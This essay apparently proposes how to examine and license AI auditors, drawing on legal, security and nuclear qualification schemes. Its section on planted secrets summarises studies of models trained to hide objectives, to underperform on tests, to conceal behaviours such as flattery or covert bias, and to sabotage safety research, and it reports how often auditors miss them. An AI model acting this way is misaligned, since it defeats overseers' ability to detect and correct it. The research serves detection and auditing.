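About half of these topics are stable. Financial auditors have long argued about how much evidence is enough, and the statistics of small samples will be the same in 2040. The others are the ones that make AI different, and they change quickly. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If half the exam covered current techniques, the examiner would have to replace much of that half nearly every year.

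So the knowledge examination should mostly cover the stable topics. Licence holders can learn the faster-changing material through regular updates, and examiners can use a practical examination to test whether candidates can apply it. Somebody could then pass the knowledge examination while knowing little about modern AI, but a few compulsory questions on how current models work would prevent the worst cases. Examiners could rewrite those questions each year without changing the rest of the examination.

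Despite the agreement on the three areas, interviewees disagreed about basic terms. Those from financial services insisted that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it loosely, while others treated it as convenient shorthand. Interviewees also meant different things by "evaluation". Examiners can't mark a question on whether an auditor did enough until they have settled what an audit is. Illinois has partly solved this by defining what the report must contain, but only for compliance with its own Act.

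The interviewees generally preferred teams of specialists to generalists, but Groves and colleagues also point out that specialists may fail to understand each other. A lead auditor therefore needs to know enough about each subject to notice when a colleague's answer doesn't fit the question. That is a reasonable standard for a general examination paper, and much lower than being able to do the colleague's job.

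For frontier models, the modular tracks that Groves and colleagues recommend could mean a general exam for everyone who signs off on evaluations, with further exams in subjects such as biology. One interviewee suggested adding separate layers for newcomers and for experienced practitioners. The tracks would also reduce a danger raised in the study, that people with a general certificate may assume they are competent in a field they have never worked in.

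Tracks are hard to examine. Perhaps only a dozen people a year would take the biology exam, and writing a good exam for so few is slow and expensive. A degree could be useful here, because a regulator could accept a doctorate in virology as evidence that someone knows virology and give that person only a short test on how to apply it to AI models.

### Writing the questions

SQE1 is a good model for the mechanics of the exam. Candidates sit its two papers on separate days, with two sessions of two hours and 33 minutes each day. Rose reports that this gives them 102 seconds per question, which will rise to 108 when the papers become shorter in January 2027. Ethics questions can come up within any subject, so candidates can't skip ethics as a separate topic. The AI safety exam should test conflicts of interest the same way.

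Each SQE1 question describes a situation and asks for the best of five answers. A question for AI auditors might describe a developer whose safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 disguised requests for help with a weapon. The developer's staff wrote 20 original requests and reworded each one 50 times. The candidate has to pick the strongest objection to the 99% block rate. The right answer is that the developer tested only about 20 ideas, so the rate is much less certain than it looks. A tempting wrong answer would be that 1,000 requests are too few.

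Examiners can test new questions by including some that don't count towards the result. If candidates with high overall scores get a question wrong as often as those with low scores, the question is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. This check needs many candidates. More than 16,200 people took some part of the SQE in 2024/25, according to the SRA's *Solicitors Qualifying Examination Annual Report 2024/25*. An AI auditing examination might have a hundred, so examiners would have to rely much more on reviewers reading the questions closely.

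### Setting the pass mark

The Angoff method is a common way to set a pass mark that allows for the difficulty of the questions. Each member of a panel of experts estimates, for every question, the chance that a candidate who is only just competent would answer correctly. The pass mark is the average of these estimates.

Suppose three experts judge five questions:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
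|---|---|---|---|---|
| What twelve failed attempts prove | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| What to do when a record is missing | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| The reworded requests | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| What an Illinois report must contain | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Why graders shouldn't know who used the model | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

The averages add up to 3.2 correct answers out of five, so the pass mark is 64%, or 64 marks out of 100 on a paper with 20 questions of each kind.

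The calculation is simple, but the estimates behind it are guesses. Expert A alone would have set the pass mark at 70, and the other two at 61. Panels usually discuss their differences and then estimate again, often after seeing how real candidates did on similar questions. The pass mark also depends heavily on how the panel defines "only just competent". In a field without an agreed standard of competence, two sensible panels could easily differ by ten marks.

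Setting a pass mark leaves room for judgment. Most American states use the Uniform Bar Examination, with the same questions and marking, but their pass marks range from 260 to 270 out of 400. A person who scores 265 is therefore deemed competent to practise in some states and not in others. The pass mark is partly a decision about how many weak lawyers to tolerate to avoid excluding good ones. Experts have to make the estimates behind it, but a regulator should choose the experts and set the mark itself.

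The SQE1 pass rate varies considerably between sittings. In July 2025, 41% of those who took both papers passed, according to the SRA's *SQE1 July 2025 Statistical Report*. In January 2026, 53% of 7,863 candidates passed, and the SRA's *SQE Update* (2026) gives a rate of 58% for first attempts. These figures imply that only about one in five of those resitting passed. The SRA attributes the changes between sittings to differences in the candidates. A low pass rate therefore does not prove that the standard is high, and a regulator of AI auditors should not judge its examination by how many people fail.

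Candidates also tend to do worse on the second paper. Solicitor News' *SQE pass rates revealed as nearly half of candidates fail key exam* (2026) reports that 62% passed the first paper in January 2026 and 57% passed the second. According to Rose, the SRA thinks tiredness may be part of the reason. If so, SQE1 partly measures stamina, and it would be fairer to let candidates take the papers months apart, as the SRA now proposes.

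### Checking that the result isn't luck

An examination is reliable if a candidate would get roughly the same result on a different set of equally hard questions. In the 100-question example, luck alone would typically move a borderline candidate's score by about 4.5 marks in either direction. (This is the square root of the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the questions, where p is the chance of answering a question correctly.) A candidate who would average 70 over many papers has about a one in fifteen chance of scoring below 64 on any one of them, and a candidate who would average 58 has about a one in eight chance of passing.

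Longer papers reduce the effect of luck. With 170 questions of the same mix, the number SQE1 papers will have from January, luck would move the score by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for only 20 questions. This is a serious problem for modular tracks, because a regulator can't add 20 questions on biology to a general paper and treat the result as a reliable test of biological knowledge.

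Resits make it more likely that a candidate will pass by luck. The candidate who would average 58 has nearly an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even without learning anything between them. The SRA nevertheless sees very little risk in unlimited resits. It cites research from other fields in which candidates kept improving up to their tenth attempt, and it trusts the design of the papers to prevent candidates from passing by luck. Its position is plausible for long papers that draw on a large stock of questions. But an AI auditing examination would start with a small stock, and someone on a fourth attempt might remember the answers. Limiting attempts to one or two a year would be sensible until examiners had written more questions.

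### What a bar examination predicts

A reliable examination can still measure the wrong thing. Showing that scores predict how well people will practise is much harder than showing that the scores are consistent, and for most of the bar examination's history nobody seriously tried. In a small 2021 experiment, 16 highly regarded American lawyers took a practice version of the national multiple-choice test. None of them would have passed, and those who had practised longest did worst. They had no reason to revise or try hard, but the result at least shows that good lawyers forget much of what they once had to know.

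The best evidence comes from Nevada. Disciplinary records are a poor measure of competence, so researchers asked new lawyers' colleagues instead. They contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had taken the state's bar examination between 2014 and February 2020 and been admitted, and 524 took part. Each named two supervisors, two peers and a judge, who rated the lawyer from one to five on Shultz and Zedeck's 26 skills. The participants also rated themselves on five of the skills.

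Ratings were only weakly linked to examination scores. The researchers compared lawyers whose scores were one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between an average candidate and one who outscores five-sixths of candidates. After allowing for age, sex, race and experience, judges rated the higher scorer better by 4% of the five-point scale (0.2 points), supervisors by 2%, and peers not at all. Supervisors rated lawyers who had passed at the first attempt about 5% higher than those who had needed another try. The separate test of practical tasks predicted ratings no better than the multiple-choice questions did.

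Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, called the relationship between multiple-choice scores and effectiveness "negligible, although positive". That seems slightly too harsh. The overall score explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on who gave them. The 12% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is comparable with many of the tests that employers use to choose staff. Lawyers also picked their own raters, who gave almost everyone between three and five, so there was little room for a difference to appear. According to UC Law SF (2025), the law school where he works, David Faigman, one of the researchers, had publicly criticised the bar examination for years before the study. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to rely on them rather than on the words used to describe them.

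A bigger problem is that all these lawyers had eventually passed. If everyone who took an examination could practise, for example, scores might explain 25% of the differences in how well they did the job. If only the top half could practise, the same scores would explain only about 11% of the differences among them, because the comparison would leave out the weakest candidates. A study of those who passed would therefore make the examination look less than half as informative as it was.

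The Nevada researchers reduced this problem by using results from first attempts. Eighty-four of their lawyers had failed the first time, and about half of those got average or better ratings. But nobody can know how the people who never passed would have performed. The study is good evidence that a few extra marks above the passing score mean very little, but much weaker evidence about whether requiring that score keeps out people who would do harm.

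Nevada's supreme court has since approved a new three-part bar examination that includes supervised practice (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*). The court kept a multiple-choice test of basic law, but students will be able to take it before they graduate.

A regulator of AI auditors could test its examination on people of all abilities, which Nevada could not do, because no licence yet keeps anyone out of the work. Before the examination has any consequences, the regulator could pay a hundred evaluators to sit it, and have experts assess samples of their past work without knowing their scores. If the true correlation between scores and quality of work were 0.3, the study's estimate would probably fall between 0.1 and 0.5. That is imprecise, but it should be enough to identify an examination whose scores are unrelated to the quality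 of people's work. Once the licence is compulsory, people who fail will stop signing audits, and the regulator will no longer be able to make a clean comparison between their work and that of people who pass.

### When the examiners fail

Examinations also fail because of simple calculation errors. In April 2024 Kaplan, the company that runs the SQE, admitted that it had told 175 people they had failed SQE1 when they had passed, because it had rounded marks at the wrong point in the calculation. Some candidates had already lost job offers. The rounding error was tiny, but many candidates score close to the pass mark, so a fraction of a mark can affect many careers. A second team that calculated the results separately before publication would probably have caught the mistake.

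California's bar examination of February 2025 had serious problems with both its software and its questions. The State Bar was short of money and had replaced the national multiple-choice test with a cheaper one of its own, which candidates could take at home or in a test centre. The software crashed, froze and lost people's answers. Two months later the State Bar revealed that a contractor, which also advised it on whether the examination was sound, had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored questions. California's supreme court lowered the pass mark to compensate, and about 56% passed, compared with 34% a year earlier. The court then ordered a return to the national test for the next sitting.

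Lowering the pass mark was probably the fairest remedy available, but it is now unclear what a pass from that sitting means. California had thousands of candidates and an experienced testing industry to help, but it allowed only about six months to write a new examination. AI regulators will also be tempted to hurry, because Illinois needs auditors from January 2028. A small trial sitting would expose most software problems cheaply. Someone other than the firm that writes the questions should judge them.

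### Examinations that AI models can pass

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar examination with a score around the top 10% of candidates. The researcher Eric Martínez later re-analysed the result and put it nearer the 69th percentile, because OpenAI's comparison group seems to have included many people who were resitting after failing. GPT-4 would still have passed, but its score was about average among those who passed.

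That result is now out of date. In 2025 researchers at New York University and the company GoodFin found that several models could pass mock versions of the hardest level of the Chartered Financial Analyst examination, including its essay questions. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Examiners should assume that any of them could pass a written test of knowledge, including one on how to evaluate AI models.

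As a result, candidates can easily cheat if nobody is watching them. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants announced in December 2025 that it would stop most at-home examinations from March 2026, because methods of cheating were improving faster than its safeguards. An AI auditing examination should take place in supervised test centres from the start. With so few candidates, this would not cost much.

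The examination can still be useful for testing people even if a model can pass it, because a person's score usually indicates related skills that the examination doesn't test directly. Someone who can explain why 1,000 reworded requests amount to only about 20 distinct ones has probably learned to look for similar problems elsewhere. A model may answer that question perfectly and then miss the same flaw in a long file of real test results. GPT-4 passed the bar examination in 2023, but that did not make it a competent lawyer. Examiners may need to be more careful with people too, since someone who has revised for months with an AI tutor may have learned the patterns of the questions better than the subject.

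Models change which knowledge is worth testing. An auditor in 2028 will be able to look up the reporting deadline in the Illinois Act in seconds, so there is little point in making candidates memorise it. But an auditor who asks a model to analyse test results has to know enough statistics to notice when the answer is wrong. The closed-book paper should concentrate on that kind of knowledge, and could be much shorter than SQE1.

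## The practical examination and supervised work

Multiple-choice questions show candidates where to look for a problem, so someone who answers correctly may still miss the same kind of problem on page 140 of a developer's report. Written questions also can't show whether a candidate will keep pressing a reluctant engineer for a missing file, or will overstate the results.

In 1990 the medical educator George Miller described four levels of professional ability, in which a person knows something, knows how to use it, shows how in a test, and does it at work. An early specification from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) put the second part of the SQE mainly at the "shows how" level. Even a good practical examination can't test the fourth level, because candidates know that someone is watching, so only supervised work shows what they routinely do on the job.

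### Simulated legal work

SQE2's 16 exercises take 14 hours, according to LawCABS's *SQE 2 assessment ready*. The SRA gives candidates the materials that a new solicitor would look up, so they don't have to memorise the details. Candidates have to notice ethical problems without being prompted. Assessors use their overall professional judgment to grade each part of a performance from A to F, then convert the grades to marks from five to zero. Skill and the correct use of law count equally.

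Legal Cheek's *SQE2 pass rate climbs again to 83%* (2026) reports that 83% of 2,966 candidates passed SQE2, the practical test, in April 2026. This rate is far higher than SQE1's, but Solicitor News points out that everyone who sits SQE2 has already passed SQE1. The high pass rate therefore doesn't show that the practical test is easy.

SQE2 has one overall pass mark for its 16 exercises, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SQE2 result from January 2026 sitting now out* (2026) explains, so excellent drafting can make up for poor advocacy. That is reasonable for solicitors, many of whom never argue in court, but it would be a mistake for AI auditors. Someone who found every error in a file and then signed an opinion the file didn't support would have failed at the main task. British driving examiners fail a learner for one dangerous mistake, however good the rest of the drive, and an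 AI auditing examination should have a similar rule for unsupported opinions.

American bar examiners are also moving towards practical tasks. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions took the first NextGen bar examination, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The examination has three sessions of three hours each (Gayle and Acosta, 2026). Each session has 40 multiple-choice questions, two groups of questions that are each based on a single set of facts, and a performance task, in which candidates use a file of documents to write something a lawyer would write, such as a memo. Themis Bar Review estimates in *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here* that each performance task takes about an hour, so these tasks take up about a third of the examination.

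Candidates receive a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate result for the practical tasks, according to The Bar Examiner (2026). So an employer can't tell whether a high score came from good work on those tasks or a good memory for rules. A regulator of AI auditors should report a separate score for each part of its exam.

The software also crashed during the first sitting in July, FindLaw (2026) reports. In May, the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *New NCBE Report Confirms NextGen Uniform Bar Exam Ready for Launch* (2026) had announced strong platform performance in a January trial. A trial sitting is still worth having, but examiners also need a way to continue when the software fails.

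In the Nevada study, an older test of practical tasks predicted colleagues' ratings no better than multiple-choice questions did. This may be because both tests mostly measured how fast people read and write at a desk. If so, an examination for AI auditors should be closer to the job than a NextGen performance task.

### Breaking into real machines

Security testers have an examination that closely resembles the job. To become an OffSec Certified Professional, a candidate connects to a small network of unfamiliar machines and has almost 24 hours to break into them while a supervisor watches by webcam. The candidate then has another 24 hours to write a report that would let a competent reader repeat each attack. Passing requires 70 points out of 100, and candidates can lose points for successful attacks they document badly.

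The practical exam format used in security testing has two features worth copying. Candidates have to find the weakness without being told what kind it is, and they have to write up their work for someone who wasn't there. But a security exam is much easier to mark than an AI auditing exam would be, because a candidate either got into the machine or didn't. An AI auditor often has to conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and examiners then have to judge the reasoning behind that conclusion.

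AI has also made hacking a less useful test of candidates. Models can now take over a simulated company network by themselves, so a candidate with unrestricted use of a model might pass while understanding very little.

### Oregon marks real work

Since 2024, law graduates in Oregon have been able to replace the bar examination with a portfolio of real work. The Oregon State Bar's *SPPE Home* lists the requirements. The graduate works under an experienced lawyer for at least 675 hours and submits eight pieces of legal writing, records of two client meetings and two negotiations, and evidence of competence in professional ethics. The employer must pay the graduate at least what it pays other recent graduates.

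The supervisor gives feedback, but the state's bar examiners decide whether the work is good enough. This avoids the main weakness of the old English training contract, which left that decision to the supervisor. Under the Oregon Board of Bar Examiners' *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), examiners are to calibrate their scoring on sample work during each grading session so that they agree on the standard. Two examiners mark each piece of writing where possible.

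The Oregon State Bar's *Justice for the People* reports that 49 lawyers qualified through the portfolio in 2025 and 311 through the bar examination. The Bar Examiner's *Admissions to the Bar by Examination and by Transferred UBE Score, 2021–2025* (2026) gives 44 and 357, but on either count the portfolio is a minor route. The portfolio has no pass rate comparable to the 74.5% that the Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025) gives for the July 2025 examination, because candidates can replace rejected work until they have enough good pieces. Nobody yet knows whether portfolio lawyers are better or worse in practice than those who took the examination.

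The portfolio takes longer to complete than the required hours. A full-time worker would finish 675 hours in about 17 weeks, but the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) gives an average of 11 months from application to admission in the first year. Everyone had exceeded the required hours while still collecting work to submit.

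Marking real work takes a lot of labour. The Oregon State Bar's *October SPPE Grading Information* (2025) warned candidates that staff could no longer check submissions for small errors in advance because there were too many. Only 51% of graders return for later sessions.

### Models with a planted secret

Examiners can't easily mark a real AI audit, because nobody has a list of everything the auditor should have found. AI researchers have avoided this problem by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it.

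In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give the answers it predicted the automated graders in its training would score highly, even where users would not want them. For example, it put chocolate in recipes that didn't need it, because documents in its training data had described graders that rewarded this. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could study its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not.

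So the exercise measured access as well as skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise with models trained to do worse on tests than they could. Investigators who could only query the models could not reliably identify the ones that were underperforming. An examiner who gives candidates too little access may therefore fail even the good ones.

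Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise much larger in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, planted each in two ways, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. They used an AI agent as the investigator because a human team can attempt an exercise only once before it knows the answer. Even with ten guesses per attempt, the agent named the behaviour in about 51% of attempts on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest.

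*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, November 2026) found that 25 human auditors, with AI assistance and 90 minutes per project, fully identified only 17% of the flaws an expert had planted in safety research. The expert was trying to deceive them, so it would be wrong to expect equally poor results with honest mistakes. Still, the finding suggests that experienced people can read a file carefully and miss most of its important flaws.

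Examiners know the right answer to a planted problem in advance. They can also give every candidate the same problem and compare the results, which they couldn't do with a portfolio of real audits.

Success in the examination may not carry over to real audits, though. Candidates know there is a planted problem to find, whereas a real auditor may read ten sound reports in a row and stop looking. Examiners also plant only the problems they can think of. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. They also found that techniques that helped their agent with easy models often made it do worse on hard ones. A candidate could become very good at finding familiar kinds of planted problems without being any better prepared for a new kind.

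For this reason, a pass should count only as evidence of basic skill. That evidence is still useful, because an examiner could plant several of the kinds of mistakes that evaluators made in 2026, such as faulty prompts and an open internet connection.

### An examination for AI auditors

Oregon's dentistry law requires the dental examination to be "elementary and practical in character" but thorough enough to test fitness to practise, according to FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 679 § 679.070*. That would be a sensible aim for AI auditors too. An examination might have four tasks, all about the same fictional developer:

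| Task | Time | What examiners mark |
|---|---|---|
| Review evaluation reports and their records | Two sessions of four hours | Planted errors found, less a deduction for false alarms |
| Question the developer's team | One hour | Whether the candidate obtains the missing facts |
| Decide whether the evidence supports six claims | 90 minutes | The decision and the reason for it |
| Write and sign an opinion | Two hours | Whether it goes further than the evidence |

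The reports would come with test settings, transcripts and emails between staff. The errors might include a score that leaves out crashed runs, or a task that no human could complete from the instructions. The subject should be harmless, because a candidate who can spot a biased sample in a test of baking advice can also spot one in a test of dangerous biology.

In the interview, an experienced evaluator would play the developer's head of testing and work from a fixed list of facts. Suppose one fact is that the team stopped every test after two hours to save money. The head of testing would admit this if asked how the team chose the time limit, but would not volunteer it. Candidates who asked only whether the team followed its procedure would get a truthful "yes" and miss the problem.

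For the third task, the developer might claim that its model breaks a safety rule in fewer than 1% of cases, and support this with 30 runs without a violation. But a model that breaks the rule nearly 10% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 30. The developer would need about 300 clean runs to support its claim to the same standard. A good candidate would write that the evidence is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, and say how many more runs to ask for.

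Candidates should be allowed to use AI tools, as they will at work. This makes the first task harder to design, because if a model can pass the review by itself, a candidate's score is a poor measure of the candidate's own ability. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, the best model working alone fully identified 32% of the flaws, nearly twice as many as the human auditors using AI, although the difference could be due to chance.

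Examiners could deal with this by giving every candidate the same AI-written review of the file. It would correctly identify some errors, miss others, and make a few confident accusations that the records contradict. Candidates would earn marks for rejecting the false accusations and finding the errors the AI missed. Before each sitting, examiners should also test the leading models on the file and replace it if they do too well. Within a few years, it may be impossible to find a file that the models don't do too well on. The file review would then carry fewer marks, and the interview and the opinion would carry more.

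Oregon requires candidates who build on AI-written text to submit the relevant parts of that text too, so that graders can judge the changes. AI auditing candidates should do the same, because an examiner can learn a lot from what a candidate chose to correct.

The examination must deduct marks for false alarms, since a candidate could otherwise find all the planted faults by listing every fault imaginable. Shenoy and colleagues found that, at a cut-off where their auditors flagged about half of the sabotaged projects, the auditors also flagged 31% of the honest ones. The examination should also include at least one sound report.

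### How many errors to plant

Suppose a report contains eight planted errors and candidates need to find six. If a candidate has the same chance p of finding each error, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the others, the chance of finding exactly k errors is C(8, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8 − k), where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from eight.

A weak candidate who finds half of such errors on average would pass 37 times in 256, or about 14% of the time. A strong candidate who finds 80% on average would pass about 80% of the time. More errors make the result less a matter of luck:

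| Planted errors | Pass mark | Weak candidate passes | Strong candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 14% | 80% |
| 24 | 18 | 1% | 81% |
| 24 | 17 | 3% | 91% |
| 24 | 16 | 8% | 96% |

Tripling the number of errors at the same 75% pass mark keeps out nearly all the weak candidates but hardly helps the strong ones pass, because their average score is close to the mark. Lowering the mark from 18 to 17 more than halves the number of strong candidates who fail and lets in only about two more weak candidates per hundred. That looks worthwhile when competent auditors are scarce.

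This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 24 errors come in groups of three, and a candidate who finds one in a group always finds the others, perhaps because all three concern small samples. The examination then has the effect of only eight independent errors, and the weak candidate's chance of passing goes back up to 14%. Examiners should therefore plant errors that call for different skills.

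The errors will also differ in difficulty. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' projects, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but all five missed two others. Errors that everyone finds or everyone misses take up time without helping to distinguish between candidates, so examiners should first test each error on people of known ability.

A more reliable examination takes longer because it needs more errors for candidates to find. At 20 minutes per error, a review with eight errors takes less than three hours, and one with 24 takes eight hours. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study had about 33 minutes per flaw and still missed most of them. At that pace, 24 errors would take 13 hours, nearly as long as all of SQE2. SQE2 candidates pay £3,086 from October 2026, and thousands of them share the fixed costs. An AI auditing examination with a hundred candidates would probably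 cost more per person, and developers or the state may have to help pay for it.

### What people learn under supervision

Under supervision, a new auditor can learn when to stop waiting for a file that a developer has been promising for six weeks, which gaps are normal, and when a client's objection is valid. An examiner can simulate an awkward interview, but not a delay that long. The supervisor can also correct habits that would never show up in two days of tests.

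*New Pathways to Practice* (Pampena, 2026) follows Bayley Rea, who failed the bar examination and later qualified through Oregon's scheme in about seven months at a small rural firm. She met her own clients and wrote on several areas of law, but had some trouble finding negotiations to take part in. Her supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank, estimated that the work amounted to one and a half times her usual caseload. Hasenbank had to review everything because her own name and licence were on it. She also learned new areas of law, and the firm hired Rea. A bar magazine would naturally choose a success to write about, but the extra workload is believable and would probably be heavier in AI auditing, where a supervisor would have to check code and experiments as well as text.

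About 93% of solicitor apprentices who have taken SQE2 have passed it, compared with 85% of all candidates, Solicitor News reports. Their lead in SQE1 is smaller, at 71% to 66%. This is what we would expect if years of office work help more with practical tasks than with knowledge. But firms choose their apprentices carefully, so some of the difference must have existed before they began work.

### Who could supervise, and how many places there would be

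When a profession requires supervised work, employers decide who can enter it. English families once paid solicitors hundreds of pounds to take on an articled clerk, who might earn nothing for years. Later, many graduates paid for the Legal Practice Course and never found a training contract. By 2012, more than one in ten law graduates in Ontario could not find the apprenticeship they needed. In 2014 the province's law society added an alternative combining a four-month course with a four-month placement.

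Some of Oregon's organisers had the same worry when applications opened, Hill writes in the ABA Journal, because there would be no places without willing supervisors. The state had 211 registered supervisors by the end of 2025, but supervisors usually register for a particular candidate who has already persuaded them, so the figure doesn't show how many places are open. Candidates have to find their own supervisor, and the state bar asks them not to send mass emails because these irritate employers.

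Supervisors would be harder to find in AI auditing than in law, at least at first. An Oregon supervisor needs at least two years' recent membership of the state bar, but Illinois won't have any lead auditors before 2028. A regulator would have to accept people from related fields, such as evaluators from METR or AISI, who know how to test a model but may never have audited a client. Experienced financial auditors know how to collect evidence and resist pressure, but may not be able to tell a good test from a bad one. Two supervisors, one from each background, could cover most of what a beginner needs. Oregon advises supervisors to take no more than two people at a time, and AI auditing would need a similar limit because the same few experts will also be doing the audits.

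Confidentiality may also limit what candidates can submit. Oregon's candidates remove clients' private details from their work before submitting it. An Illinois developer can restrict copying and make auditors read its records on its own premises, so a candidate may have only a heavily redacted report to submit. Examiners could read the work there if the developer agreed. It would be simpler to let candidates audit a model whose weights anyone can download. They could then submit everything, and wouldn't need an employer's permission to start. But they would miss the experience of dealing with a developer's staff, which the interview in the examination would only partly replace.

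Requiring candidates to work for a fixed period under a licensed auditor would therefore be a poor entry rule in the first few years. It would let a handful of organisations control who joins the profession, and many of the supervisors would be new to the role themselves. A portfolio of two or three evaluations, at least one of them done under an experienced evaluator, would be easier to complete. Independent examiners should mark it, as in Oregon, and should question candidates about it in person, since an AI model could have written most of the text.

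## Continuing education or repeated testing

An auditor who qualifies in 2028 could still be signing reports in 2038. By then she will know far more about clients and evidence, but some of what she learned about AI models will be wrong. To try to keep her up to date, a regulator can require her to complete hours of training, as American lawyers must; make her responsible for her own competence, as English solicitors are; or test her again, as American nuclear reactor operators are tested every year.

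### Hours of training for American lawyers

Minnesota and Iowa began to require continuing legal education in 1975, and most states now do. New York, for example, requires experienced lawyers to complete 24 hours of accredited courses every two years, including at least four on ethics and professionalism. Lawyers can mostly choose their own courses, so a divorce lawyer could fill many of the hours with courses on shipping law. The provider records who attended, but lawyers don't normally have to show that they learned anything.

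Course hours are easy to count, and a fixed minimum protects junior lawyers whose employers would rather have them working. But researchers have hardly studied whether the courses make lawyers more competent, and much of the published work reports lawyers' opinions of the courses. States adopted the rule at different times, so researchers could compare them, as Barrios did with accountants. The obvious outcome to measure is professional discipline, though, and disciplinary cases are seldom about competence. Rima Sirota, a law professor at Georgetown University, found so little evidence on lawyers that she turned to studies of doctors.

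### Solicitors stop counting

Solicitors in England and Wales also used to have to do 16 hours of training a year, at least a quarter of it in accredited courses, and declare that they had done so. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) then asked for permission to abolish the rule. Its *Application made by the Solicitors Regulation Authority Board* (2014) calls the number of hours arbitrary and says solicitors often chose training to reach the total, whether or not it was relevant to their work. The rule was also hard to enforce meaningfully.

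Some of the 64 respondents to the SRA's consultation feared that small firms would cut their training budgets, or that some solicitors would stop training altogether. Others asked how the SRA would check compliance. The SRA relied mainly on a new yearly declaration and more guidance, and accepted that it would not catch every case of incompetence. It repealed the hours rule on 1 November 2016 (SRA, 2016).

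Ten years later, the critics look partly right. Solicitors still train. The SRA's *Annual assessment of continuing competence 2026* (2026) describes a review of 123 solicitors in criminal and civil law, all of whom had done some training in the past year. But most of those who kept a record had completed only one to four activities, usually on technical law, and just under half of the records did not explain how the solicitor had identified the need for the training. In earlier reviews, the SRA found that 65% of landlord and tenant solicitors had listed their training without explaining why they needed it, and that more than 70% of family solicitors had recorded no training in ethics.

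These figures mostly describe record-keeping, since a solicitor may learn a great deal from a mistake and write nothing down, and the SRA did not assess the quality of anyone's learning. Competence-related reports to the SRA rose from 2,720 in 2024 to 4,038 in 2025, but total reports also rose, and the share about competence stayed at 23%. Nobody has made a good comparison of solicitors' work before and after 2016, so nobody knows whether the reform made that work better or worse.

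The SRA now proposes to make solicitors keep training records for three years and spend at least three hours a year discussing ethics in small groups. It would also gain the power to order some or all solicitors to train in a particular subject. Manchester Law Society's *SRA Continuing Competence Consultation* (2026) calls the proposals potentially the most significant change since 2016, and notes that the SRA does not want to bring back compulsory hours. The three hours of ethics are a small exception. Local Government Lawyer's *Continuing competence format proposed by SRA "overly restrictive and impractical"* reports that the Law Society welcomes the ethics hours but warns that the proposals as a whole could burden firms.

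The main problem with this approach for AI auditors is that people can't reflect on a gap in their knowledge that they don't know they have, and better records would not solve it. A solicitor who misses a change in the law may find out when an opponent cites it in court. An auditor who has never heard of a new way for tests to fail will honestly declare that she is up to date, and may sign several reports before anyone corrects her.

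### Reactor operators sit tests every year

A reactor operator's licence lasts six years and covers a single plant. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, operators follow consecutive training programmes of up to 24 months each. Each programme includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators also take a practical test every year, usually in a simulator of their own control room. They must practise 27 listed situations and tasks, some of them every year, including a loss of cooling water, and the rest every two years.

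Operators must also keep doing the job. Anyone who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duties. The programme must keep operators informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. A separate set of rules in the eCFR, written with newer types of reactor in mind, sets the same 24-month limit.

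Nuclear plants write and mark their operators' requalification tests, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks them. According to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors who find flaws in more than 20% of the written questions they review must read a second version of the test. If more than 20% of operators or crews fail, the NRC treats this as a performance deficiency, and a failure rate of 50% or more can lead to a full inspection of the training. Operators who fail receive more training and take another test. The NRC can also give the tests itself if it loses confidence in a plant, an option that the Federal Register (1994) traces to a 1987 rule.

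Every operator goes through this, so there is no comparison group to show how many accidents it has prevented. The job is also easier to test than an AI auditor's. An operator runs one machine and can practise the correct response to a loss of cooling water until it is automatic, while an auditor may face a different developer and a new model each year.

The minimum practice requirement would still suit AI auditors, since someone who signs one report every three years will get rusty however many courses she attends. Retraining after a failed test would suit them too. But a regulator should not let auditing firms write the tests for their own staff the way nuclear plants do. The NRC budgets about 96 hours to inspect each plant's programme every two years. With only a few dozen auditors, writing one test for everybody would probably be cheaper than inspecting each firm's programme.

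### The evidence from doctors

The evidence on training is much better for doctors. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021) reviewed 215 studies of whether courses and workshops change what health professionals do. The studies involved more than 28,000 professionals. The reviewers looked for randomised trials and measured how often professionals followed a recommended practice, such as prescribing a particular drug.

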